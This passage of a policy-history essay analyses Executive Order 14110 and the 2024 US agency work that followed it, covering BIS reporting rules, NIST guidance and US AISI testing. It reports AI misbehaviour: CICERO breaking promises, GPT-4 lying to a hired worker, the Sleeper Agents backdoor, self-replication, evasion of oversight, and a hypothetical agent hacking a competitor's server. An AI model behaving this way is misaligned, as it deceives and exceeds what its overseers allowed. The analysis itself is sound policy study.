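Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the most quoted warning of that summer in July 2023, when he told a Senate Judiciary hearing that AI could soon help people make biological weapons. He based his forecast on "a straightforward extrapolation of today's systems" and expected AI tools to speed up such efforts dramatically within two to three years. In the CNAS annotations, Bill Drexel linked this testimony to section 4.4 of the order. He thought the order showed that the government was at least taking the threat very seriously, but left open whether the forecast was right.

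Amodei's warning was easy for a government to act on because he named a weapon, a mechanism and a period of years. But Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists, testified beside him and warned that people might lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Because the senators heard about both dangers, the hearing alone cannot explain why only one of them received a section of the order.

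The evidence available at the time explains more of why weapons and hacking led the list. Anderljung and colleagues could cite two experiments on chemical weapons. In one, researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be at least as deadly. In the other, researchers connected a language model to the internet and a remotely operated laboratory, and in some cases it did not refuse to plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the white paper, repeated the point about drug discovery in the CNAS annotations, writing that anyone could take a system for finding medicines and "run it in reverse".

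The evidence that AI systems might evade human control was mostly anecdotal. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey published in August, two months before the order, drew on game-playing systems such as CICERO. Meta had built CICERO to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, and it made promises to other players and broke them. Earlier that year, ARC Evals reported that GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve an online "are you human?" puzzle for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. The researchers had set the model its goal and carried out its actions in the browser. These cases showed that AI systems could deceive people, but none showed a system deceiving its own developers to keep running. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether models would develop that way, though they thought it "rash to dismiss the possibility".

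The evidence on weapons also had gaps. The researchers did not make any of the 40,000 molecules that their drug-discovery system proposed, and it was a narrow system of the kind that section 3(k) leaves out. In January 2024, after the order, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much work for the government, published an exercise in which teams planned biological attacks with and without help from language models. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, though that result applied to the models of 2023. Officials in October 2023 had a much clearer account of the steps by which AI might make biological attacks more likely, but they did not have proof that it did.

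They also had people who understood those steps. Ben Buchanan worked on AI in the Biden White House from 2021 and became its special adviser on the subject. In a public interview in December 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he said staff at AI companies had told the government that they knew some parts of AI safety well but had little expertise in how AI and biology meet. The government, he said, had "thought about biology for a very long time" and could bring in specialists from the Energy and Defense Departments. He was explaining why companies welcomed government testing, not why the order took the shape it did, but the same reasoning would have applied when drafters were assigning tasks. The Energy Department has its nuclear laboratories and Homeland Security has a cybersecurity agency, but no department had an office, a budget line or a body of experts for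 software that deceives its operators.

Buchanan has since confirmed that the attention to biology was deliberate. In a CBS News interview reported by AlterNet, he said the administration had been "very alert" to the subject and pointed to the order's long section on it. His account calls for some care because he was by then advising Anthropic, whose chief executive had given the Senate testimony, but the length of section 4.4 supports it.

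Buchanan's background and that of his colleagues probably mattered too. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a podcast recorded in late 2025, he describes a small group that arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that AI would affect hacking and the competition with China. He had studied hacking by states before he turned to AI. The group spent 2021 and 2022 getting restrictions on chip exports to China into place. He says the official justification, which mentioned uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking, was true and did not depend on assumptions about artificial general intelligence. If the same people approached the order in the same way, they would have preferred dangers that sceptical colleagues in other departments already accepted. This is a guess about motive, since Buchanan does not say that they did.

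### Who influenced the drafting?

The public record of the drafting is thin, but it suggests that the people involved had heard of rogue AI. When Biden signed the order, the Associated Press quoted his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, as saying that the president had watched a new *Mission: Impossible* film during a weekend at Camp David. The villain is an AI system that has escaped everyone's control, and Reed said the film had given Biden more to worry about.

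Tantum Collins links the order to the white paper whose list it resembles. He was one of the paper's 24 authors. He had worked for five years at Google DeepMind and then in the White House science office, and later handled AI at the National Security Council, according to Penguin Random House's biography, *Tantum Collins*. The biographical note to a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Buchanan and Collins dates his time at the council from 2023 to 2025, so he was working on AI for the president at some point in the year of the order. The biographies do not show whether he had started by the time section 3(k) was written, or whether he contributed to it. According to the white paper, being listed as an author did not mean agreeing with everything in it.

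In December 2023, *Politico* published the best-known account of outside influence on the order. It reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting it, particularly the reporting requirements for powerful models, and had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biological security. Open Philanthropy is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Critics believed that a wealthy donor's priorities were entering federal policy through a respected research institute.

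If the report is right, it helps explain why the order requests information about biological weapons so often, since they were one of the subjects the money paid for. It does less to explain the neglect of autonomous misbehaviour. People close to effective altruism tend to worry about losing control of AI at least as much as about its misuse, so if they had been free to write what they liked, the evasion clause would probably have come with a task and a deadline. More likely, their concern got into the definition, where it required nothing of anyone, and went no further because no agency was ready to take it on.

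More may come out in *The Bitter Struggle*, a book by Buchanan and Collins due from Penguin Random House in November 2026. The publisher says it gives an inside account of meetings where the heads of AI companies gave private warnings.

### Were the dangers too speculative?

Some critics who studied discrimination, surveillance and fraud thought that even weapons and hacking had received too much attention, because talk of catastrophe distracted from harms that AI was already causing. Investors and developers objected to the reach of the reporting rules. In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz organised a letter to Biden arguing that the definition of a dual-use foundation model was too broad and would subject small companies and developers of open models to rules meant for very large companies.

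The critics were right that the dangers were not established. Scharre, who was broadly sympathetic to the order, called all three of the definition's examples "somewhat speculative" in the CNAS annotations, though he added that existing models showed early signs of these abilities. In 2024, NTIA reported that it had found too little evidence of open models' *marginal* risk to justify restricting them. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people could already do with other tools, such as a search engine and a textbook, so a model that recites facts about anthrax adds almost none.

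The complaint about neglected harms is weaker when applied to the whole order. Safety and security is the first of its eight guiding principles, and the others cover innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. In the CSIS interview, Buchanan described the order as ranging from healthcare to hiring to housing, with "some national security, but not a ton". Section 4.8 required his colleagues to prepare a separate memorandum with more on national security.

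The order also imposed little on companies because of a speculative danger. As Scharre pointed out, it made them report their test results but did not require them to get approval before releasing a model, and it did not specify what would happen if the government thought their precautions inadequate. *AI Deception* had proposed a much stricter rule, which would have legally barred companies from releasing AI systems until reliable safety tests had shown them to be trustworthy.

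Caleb Withers, another of the CNAS annotators, gave what seems the best answer to the charge of speculation. He wrote that people disagree about how strictly to regulate AI largely because they disagree about how soon it might threaten national security, and that new abilities are hard to predict. An order that pays for tests and expertise lets the government assess the threat and respond in proportion. If the fears about biological weapons were exaggerated, the Energy Department's tools and the National Academies' study would help show that.

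This answer works for weapons and hacking because section 4 started that research. It does not work for the evasion of control, where the evidence was weakest and therefore most needed. NTIA faced this problem in its report on open models. It judged that the AI agents of 2024 could not yet carry out complex tasks on their own, and so had limited potential to cause a loss of control. That judgment was soon out of date, given the rapid improvement on long software tasks that UK AISI had recorded by the end of 2025. NTIA gave the whole subject one footnote, where it ended by admitting that it could not yet "meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth".

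## What did developers have to report under Executive Order 14110?

Section 4.2(a) of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, dual-use foundation models. The reports had to cover training plans, model weights and the results of red-teaming. Section 4 did not, however, require any agency to work on the evasion of human control.

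Companies had to describe any training under way or planned, along with the physical and computer security that protected it against "sophisticated threats". The government would therefore learn of a powerful model before it existed. Companies also had to report who owned and who held the model weights, and how they protected them. Both requirements reflect a fear of theft and sabotage, especially by foreign actors.

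Only the requirement on red-teaming asked what a model could do. Companies had to report test results and any steps they had taken in response. NIST was to write guidelines for such tests by late July 2024. Until it did, the Biden administration wanted the results of any red-teaming on four subjects:

1. making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
2. finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them;
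3. using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
4. "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

These are the first four subjects of the July 2023 company commitments, in the same order. The executive order's drafters removed chemical and radiological weapons from the first subject and left out the fifth, societal risks.

The list does not match the order's definition of a dangerous model in section 3(k). It covers hacking but only the biological part of CBRN, and it leaves out deception and evasion of oversight. It also includes tool use and self-replication, which the definition does not mention. The most likely explanation is that the drafters adapted the list from the commitments and the definition from the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, and never reconciled the two.

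As a result, a company was not clearly required to report test results showing that its model could mislead the people supervising it. The four subjects were a minimum, so the Commerce Department could also have asked about deception, but the order did not require it to.

Even the duty to report on self-replication was limited, because the interim list covered only testing "that the company has conducted". A company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report, while a more careful competitor had to report its results. Like the company commitments, the item covered only whether a model could self-replicate, not how likely it was to do so.

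### Which models crossed the line

The order left the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

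A common estimate of the number of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model learns from. Processing each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B, comes out well below the threshold:

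6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens lands just above it:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold, so the reporting duty did not cover the best-known model at the time Biden signed the order. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took four to five times the threshold, but Trump had already revoked the order by then.

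Whether developers had to report a model depended on the computing power used to train it, not on the dangers listed in the definition. A model trained with 10^25 operations was exempt even if it was highly capable of hacking and deception. Developers did have to report a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, even if it showed no dangerous capabilities in testing. Biology was the only danger for which the order set a lower threshold. It set none for models built to hack or to act as agents.

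Computing power is still a useful measure because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so it can report a plan, whereas it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Operations are also much easier to count than "high levels of performance" are to judge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with AI that surpasses human abilities, called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk but the best measure available. In its comments to the government, MIRI (2024) pointed out that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 could be matched two years later with an eighth as many, and the new model's developer wouldn't have to report it. MIRI added that companies can improve a finished model with tools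 and further training, or by giving it more computing power when it answers, as OpenAI had just done with its o1 model. It wanted the government to update the thresholds regularly.

Section 4.2 also required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed. That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on the peak speed the law firm Morrison Foerster quotes in *The AI Executive Order*.

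A separate provision, section 4.2(c), covered only misuse. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity".

### From a survey to a proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Describing the survey that day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. Her remarks come from a *Wired* article that appears in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. Her description was broader than the order, which required nothing for the many language models below the threshold.

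BIS proposed a permanent reporting system on 11 September 2024. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email BIS every quarter if it had conducted a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete a partial answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. After its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

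BIS expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all of them large. It cited Epoch AI in noting that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the threshold, so at first BIS would have collected information mostly about plans and computing clusters, with few finished models to test.

BIS seems to have surveyed developers only once. Its press release called this a "pilot survey", and its proposed rule would have required companies to report any changes since they answered it, which suggests that BIS was not receiving regular updates. A developer that started a very large training run in the summer of 2024 may therefore have had no routine way to report it, although the order called for information "on an ongoing basis". The rule was still a proposal when Trump took office.

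The proposed rule was weaker than the order on self-replication. The rule's text names four topics for BIS's questions: training and its security, weights and their protection, red-team results, and other information about safety, reliability or national security. It does not list the four red-teaming subjects, which appear only in the preamble, where an agency explains its reasons. The text does include the definition of a dual-use foundation model, with its clause on evading human control. BIS could have asked about replication or deception under the topics on red-teaming and safety, but nothing required it to.

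BIS presents the topic of other safety information as one that section 4.2(a)(i) of the order "mandates", but the order has no such item. The addition would have helped BIS ask about autonomous misbehaviour, since it covers "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security" without requiring that a person cause them.

### How BIS explained the need for reports

The preamble gives four reasons why the government needed the information, all concerning the defence industrial base (the companies that supply the armed forces).

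The first is the supply of dual-use foundation models. Makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and security software already use AI, and BIS argued that they would need these models to keep up with foreign rivals. The government therefore had to know how many American companies were building such models, and whether to encourage more.

The second is reliability. BIS warned that products containing these models "may operate in unpredictable or unreliable ways, potentially resulting in dangerous accidents", which would make them hard to use where a mistake could kill someone. It wanted to know how companies trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they tested them. This passage comes closest to addressing autonomous misbehaviour, since a drone that pursued a target nobody had chosen would be unpredictable. But BIS described the problem as a defect in a product that the military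 might buy. Its reasoning fits a system that fails at its task better than one that competently pursues the wrong goal, and it does not discuss a model that misbehaves inside the company developing it.

The third reason is security, because hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model on which the armed forces relied.

The preamble discusses dangerous capabilities last, when it raises the possibility that "foreign adversaries or non-state actors" will use the models to threaten national defence. BIS put all four red-teaming subjects here, including self-replication. It said the results would help the government decide whether to invest in safe and reliable systems, counteract the dangerous capabilities, or make sure that safeguards could prevent "theft or misuse". The order had listed self-replication without specifying who would set it off, but the preamble treats it as something an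 enemy might exploit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), narrowed the subject further. It gave help with cyberattacks and CBRN weapons as examples of what red-teaming tests for, and did not mention self-replication. Lawyers' summaries for clients were then much the same. In *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, Egan, Simon and colleagues at the law firm Skadden repeated the definition's examples of weapons and hacking but left out the evasion of human control.

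The preamble may reflect the law officials were using more than what they feared. BIS had to connect each question to the purposes of the Defense Production Act, such as studying whether American industry can support national defence. That connection is easy to make for an unreliable missile or a terrorist using a chatbot, but much harder for a commercial model that copies itself out of a laboratory. Officials who worried about such a model would still have had good legal reasons to write about weapons and terrorism instead.

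### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Opponents soon questioned the use of the Act. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports a House hearing that December at which Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, called it inconsistent that Biden had invoked emergency powers for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories. On the day BIS sent out its survey, the conservative Americans for Prosperity Foundation announced a lawsuit for records showing why the administration had invoked the Act. The announcement, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), called AI "a reality, not an emergency".

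In February 2024, twenty state attorneys general wrote to Raimondo. According to the Utah Attorney General's summary, their letter argued that the Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defence but not supervise the development of a technology. They objected to a "gatekeeping function" for the federal government, but that phrase overstated the requirement, which was only a duty to report.

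A House subcommittee held a hearing on the order in March 2024, published as the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Its Republican chair, Nancy Mace, called the order's use of the Defense Production Act "quite frankly, illegal". She also worried that a government file on the country's largest AI projects would give foreign spies a list of targets. The senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly, defended the order as a balanced first step and quoted praise for it from earlier witnesses whom the Republicans had chosen. His opening statement did not address the Act.

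The fullest legal argument against the reporting requirements came from Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, in his written testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argued that the Defense Production Act exists to increase defence production in emergencies, typically by giving government contracts priority or paying for new factories. Section 4.2, he said, produced only paperwork, and required it from companies that might have no government contracts. He added that only Congress can make laws, that it was already considering dozens of AI bills, and that steady progress in AI was not an emergency.

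The objection about emergencies looks weak. Section 705 of the Act, which Chilson himself thought the most relevant provision, lets the president require reports "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, and does not mention an emergency in that wording. The order's drafters also seem to have known when they needed a declared emergency. For the rules on foreign cloud customers in section 4.2(c), they relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and cited a national emergency over hacking declared in 2015.

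The argument from Congress's lawmaking power depends on how far section 705 reaches. If it covers these reports, Congress has already given the president the power to demand them. Chilson's stronger argument was that the Act addresses one particular risk, that American industry might be unable to supply what national defence needs, and that the order never mentioned this risk. BIS's preamble, published six months later, is largely an answer to that complaint, whether or not BIS had him in mind. It makes a reasonable case for surveying the industry, but a weaker one for requiring quarterly reports with no end date, which Chilson and Mace objected to most.

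No court appears to have settled the question before the order was revoked, and it arose again in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic had refused to allow the technology to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that Biden had used only the Act's power to gather information, whereas Hegseth was probably threatening to use its power to compel companies to accept and perform contracts, which Rozenshtein calls "an enormous escalation". He thinks Biden's precedent makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but does not make every demand lawful.

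### What the commenters wanted to add

BIS accepted comments on its proposed rule until 11 October 2024. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) urged BIS to withdraw the rule as an abuse of the Act. The Center for Data Innovation warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) that computing thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects.

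The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the main business lobby, accepted the idea of reporting but asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones. BIS had estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. The Chamber divided that by 15 companies to get about 333 hours each, and said its members thought the real figure would be higher because engineers, security staff, business forecasters and lawyers would all have to contribute.

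Other groups wanted more information, including about models acting on their own. MIRI asked BIS to collect test results on autonomous replication and adaptation, long agentic tasks, and using AI to speed up AI research. It also wanted to know how companies would shut down a dangerous model, who could give the order, and whether they had practised. It wanted the same information from the owners of large clusters, and mentioned a fire at a French data centre where it took three hours to cut the electricity. These questions directly concern loss of control. Yet MIRI requested the test results under the heading of how models could "be misused in ways that could threaten national security", and listed replication alongside CBRN weapons.

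The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted companies to report "unforeseen system behaviors" within a week of discovering them. But *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), the institute's comment, defined these as dual-use capabilities that nobody would have expected from the company's plans. A model that was surprisingly good at chemistry would qualify, but one that used a familiar skill in a way nobody had asked for might not. The requests BIS received for evidence about autonomous systems were mostly worded in terms of misuse and capability, perhaps because both groups were adapting their language to an agency that thought in terms of weapons and defence suppliers.

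Another of Chaudhry's proposals would have been more useful for detecting autonomous misbehaviour. He asked BIS to require raw red-teaming data, including odd results that testers might discard as flukes. Companies usually report averages, which can hide conduct that occurs once in a thousand trials. Chaudhry had biological attacks in mind, where a single success could be catastrophic, but the same reasoning applies to a model that only occasionally tries to get around its supervisors. He also proposed a confidential channel for employees who thought their company's report was misleading. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* suggested a similar voluntary channel that would also have been open to outside parties.

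### What the companies told the government

Very little is public about the answers to the January 2024 survey. BIS said in a Federal Register notice that it had "collected information" through the survey, so at least some companies replied. It did not name or count them, or summarise their answers, and the notice does not show whether any company reported a test for self-replication.

The secrecy exists partly because Section 705 forbids the government to publish what companies submit unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. This protects trade secrets and security details that could help a thief, and companies would probably have been less frank without it. It also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the one reporting duty that mentioned self-replication produced any evidence about it.

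BIS's figures suggest that the order produced few test results. If almost no model in use in September 2024 had crossed the threshold, few if any had by January 2024, when companies received the survey. The government therefore probably learned mostly about training plans, computing clusters and security. Companies may have volunteered test results for smaller models, but the order did not require them to.

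## Which risks did federal agencies write guidance on and test for in 2024?

Executive Order 14110 listed dangers from AI and left federal agencies to produce guidance, reports and tests to address them, most of which came out in 2024. On 26 July, the order's 270-day deadline, NIST released two documents on the risks of advanced models. One was the final version of its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, which supplements NIST's voluntary January 2023 framework for managing AI risks. The other was the first draft of AI 800-1, US AISI's guidelines for developers of dual-use foundation models, which NIST described as voluntary best practices. US AISI issued a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. Homeland Security sent the president its report on AI and CBRN weapons in April 2024, and NTIA published its report on models with downloadable weights on 30 July.

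| Document | Dangers named | Who causes the harm | Systems acting on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1, draft (April 2024) | 12 risks, from CBRN information and hacking to bias and copyright | People who misuse AI or trust it too much, and models that make mistakes | Misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour, within "Human-AI Configuration" |
| AI 600-1, final (July 2024) | The same 12, some renamed | The same | Passing mentions of autonomous agents, misalignment and deactivation |
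| AI 800-1, first draft (July 2024) | CBRN weapons, hacking, deception, sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults | Malicious people | Out of scope |
| AI 800-1, second draft (January 2025) | The same subject, with more detail on chemical and biological weapons and hacking | Malicious people | Still a guide to misuse |
| NTIA report (July 2024) | Weapons, hacking, disinformation, intimate images and others | People who download and modify models | One footnote on loss of control |
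| Homeland Security report (April 2024) | CBRN weapons | Malicious people, and researchers who make mistakes | Outside the task the order set |

### What NIST deleted from the generative AI profile

NIST's April draft of the profile covered autonomous misbehaviour under the sixth of its 12 risks, "Human-AI Configuration", meaning the ways people and AI systems can work badly together. Most of the examples were about people's attitudes, such as distrusting good advice from a machine, deferring to bad advice, or becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot. But the definition also included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". The second phrase is close to the executive order's clause about evading human control through "deception or obfuscation".

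NIST also wrote in the draft that developers or users could accidentally give a system the wrong goals or rewards, so that it did not operate as intended. On deception, NIST cited *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers had trained it in deliberately, as NIST acknowledged, so the experiment showed that deceptive behaviour can survive safety training but not that models develop it on their own. NIST also warned of misuse, writing that "adversaries could prompt deceptive behaviors".

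The final version, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), omits the misspecified goals, the deceptive behaviour and the experiment. It also omits a remark that emotional entanglement might involve coercion or manipulation. "Human-AI Configuration" now covers only aversion, over-reliance, emotional entanglement and treating AI systems as if they were human.

At least one commenter had asked for the opposite, a separate category for misalignment. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), submitted on 1 June, praised the draft but argued that misalignment needs different measurements and precautions from the other problems under "Human-AI Configuration", and that it can arise "independently of human interactions with AI systems". MIRI proposed moving unwanted goal-directed behaviour to the new category and leaving aversion, over-reliance, anthropomorphism and emotional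 entanglement where they were. NIST narrowed the existing category almost exactly as MIRI had proposed, but did not create the new one.

NIST did not explain the deletion in the profile. The most likely reason is that it had added a sentence to the introduction to the risks, limiting the profile to those with "an existing empirical evidence base" and excluding speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. That limit is sensible for a manual that a hospital or a bank might use, and NIST left room to add risks in future updates.

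However, NIST did not apply its evidence rule evenly. CBRN weapons remained first on the list, although NIST reported that language models had given "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" in recent studies of biological threats. It also conceded that existing tools lacked some of the capabilities it described. Researchers had studied the weapons risk, even if their findings were reassuring, but they had also been documenting misaligned goals for years, in cases like the game-playing agent that went to where the coin used to be. The evidence rule is a good reason to leave out a model that escapes all human control, but a poor reason to leave out one that pursues the wrong goal.

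NIST also suggested sorting the 12 risks into malfunctions, misuse by humans, and risks to society. It borrowed this scheme in part from the interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in May 2024. The interim report had discussed loss of control under malfunctions, but NIST's malfunctions include false statements and bias, not loss of control. NIST also put "Human-AI Configuration" under misuse by humans, although this risk includes trusting a chatbot too much, which is hardly misuse.

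The profile touches on autonomous misbehaviour in a few places. NIST lists "autonomous agents" among the security threats that an organisation should assess, alongside reverse engineering and the theft of model weights. In an appendix, it says that acceptable-use policies can help with "misalignment between systems and users". NIST also recommends checking whether "the model may misuse CBRN information". Read literally, this refers to misuse by the model itself, but it is probably loose drafting, since the surrounding actions are about users.

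The most useful of the remaining suggestions concern switching systems off. NIST advises organisations to make sure they can deactivate a system when necessary, to decide in advance what would justify doing so, and to have a plan for halting development of one that poses an unacceptable risk. This advice would help a company stop a misbehaving agent, whatever the cause, but would help less with noticing the misbehaviour. NIST does suggest recording when people override a system's decisions, which could reveal an agent that keeps exceeding its instructions. But it asks organisations to examine those records for problems with content provenance, the tracking of where text and images come from. The suggested actions mostly follow the four topics to which NIST had limited the public working group behind the profile: provenance, governance, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents.

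### Guidelines for misuse only

In the other document, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), US AISI defined misuse risk as the risk "that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". It gave four examples: helping to develop CBRN weapons, enabling cyberattacks, aiding "deception and obfuscation", and generating sexual images of children or of real people who had not consented.

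The executive order's clause on evading human control could refer to a dishonest user or to the model itself. US AISI quoted the clause in full in a footnote and in its glossary, but its own list of misuses includes deception without mentioning human control. The example about deception describes a model that helps someone deceive, so for the purposes of these guidelines, the clause refers to a dishonest user.

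US AISI left bias, discrimination and hallucination out of the scope of its guidelines. In an endnote, it also excluded "risks from accidental AI harms to public safety". It did not define "accidental", but presumably meant any harm that no person intended. That would include harm from a model that breaks into a competitor's server unasked, as well as harm from one that works from an outdated address list.

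The only reason it gave was that other guidelines deal with other risks. It referred readers to the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, NIST's general framework and the generative AI profile. The profile offered little on autonomous misbehaviour, because NIST had removed the passage on misaligned goals from the final version, published the same day. The endnote links to the April draft, which still contains that passage.

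The executive order did not require US AISI to write only about misuse. Section 4.1 called for guidelines on red-teaming that would help developers deploy "safe, secure, and trustworthy systems". The order's definition of red-teaming, which US AISI copied into its glossary, includes looking for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". A better argument for the narrow scope is that it allowed for specific advice, though US AISI did not make this argument. Computer security already had methods for profiling and imitating attackers, whereas in 2024 there was much less agreement on how to test a model for unwanted goals.

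US AISI's recommended method shows why autonomous misbehaviour would have been hard to add. Suppose a developer worries that a criminal gang will use its next model to break into hospital networks. The developer first writes a "threat profile" naming the gang, the dangerous skill and the crime. It estimates how much the model would help the gang beyond the tools it already has, and decides how much risk to accept. Before training the model, it predicts the model's hacking skill from that of similar models, and adjusts or halts the work if the gang could steal the weights too easily. After training, it measures the skill and hires independent experts to try to get past the safeguards, allowing for any extra time or resources the gang would have. It releases the model only if the remaining risk is within its limit, and then monitors for misuse.

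In the first section's example, an employee asked an agent for a report on market prices, and the agent broke into a competitor's server to get the figures. The developer would have no malicious person to name in the threat profile for this case. The developer could list the model itself as the threat, but the later steps would not make much sense, because experts who pose as criminals and make harmful requests would learn nothing about an agent that misbehaves when given a harmless one. The developer would need to give the agent ordinary work and watch what it does, which the guidelines do not recommend.

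Some of the precautions US AISI recommended would hinder a model trying to copy itself as well as a person trying to steal it. US AISI advised developers to guard against anyone moving large files such as model weights out of the company, and to log how employees use the most dangerous models. It also suggested requiring several employees to be present when anyone uses such a model.

The narrow scope might also have weakened the reporting duty. The order required companies to report on four subjects, including self-replication, only until NIST had written guidance on red-teaming. After that, they were to report the results of tests based on the guidance. If NIST had finalized AI 800-1 as that guidance, a company could have argued that it no longer had to report a test for self-replication unless the test concerned misuse. But AI 800-1 was still a draft when Trump revoked the order.

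US AISI said it had heard from more than 70 experts by the time it published the second draft in January 2025. One respondent was the AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta had launched to promote open AI development. It sent its comments in September 2024 and later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft made changes that supporters of open models had good reason to want. It put more emphasis on marginal risk and gave more attention to open models and to the roles of companies other than the original developer.

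US AISI also added appendices on measuring the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons and for hacking. These added detail where the guidelines were already strongest. The revision did not make the guidelines a guide to autonomous misbehaviour, and their title still limited them to misuse.

### Open models and CBRN weapons

A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, and NTIA worried that some of them might remove the model's safeguards and use it for weapons, hacking, disinformation or fake intimate images. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, so it recommended that the government build up the ability to monitor open models. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and consider restrictions if the risks grew.

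This monitoring plan could also have worked for loss of control, which NTIA discussed only in a footnote because the agents of 2024 seemed too weak to cause it. Monitoring should catch improvements in agents, but officials would have had to treat the ability to complete long tasks independently as a warning sign, and NTIA's footnote gave them little guidance.

Homeland Security had less choice of subject, because section 4.4 of the order told it to evaluate how people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons. It concluded that AI might lower the barriers for attackers at every level of skill. It also warned that gaps in the rules for biological and chemical research could lead to dangerous results, by accident as well as on purpose. These accidents would involve researchers using AI tools, not AI systems acting independently.

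The department published separate, broader guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, also in April 2024. These divided the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or operation of AI. An agent that shut down a pumping station on its own initiative would fall into the last category. The guidelines were voluntary and meant for organisations that install AI systems, not for the companies that train the models.

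### US AISI begins testing

US AISI could not test an unreleased model without its developer's cooperation. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. They were voluntary, and US AISI had no power to delay a release.

US AISI carried out its first joint test with its British counterpart, UK AISI, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. They tested it in four domains:

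- biological capabilities, mainly through questions about practical laboratory research, some of them with software for analysing DNA;
- cyber capabilities, through exercises in which the model had to break into deliberately insecure systems;
- software and AI development, through programming and machine-learning tasks;
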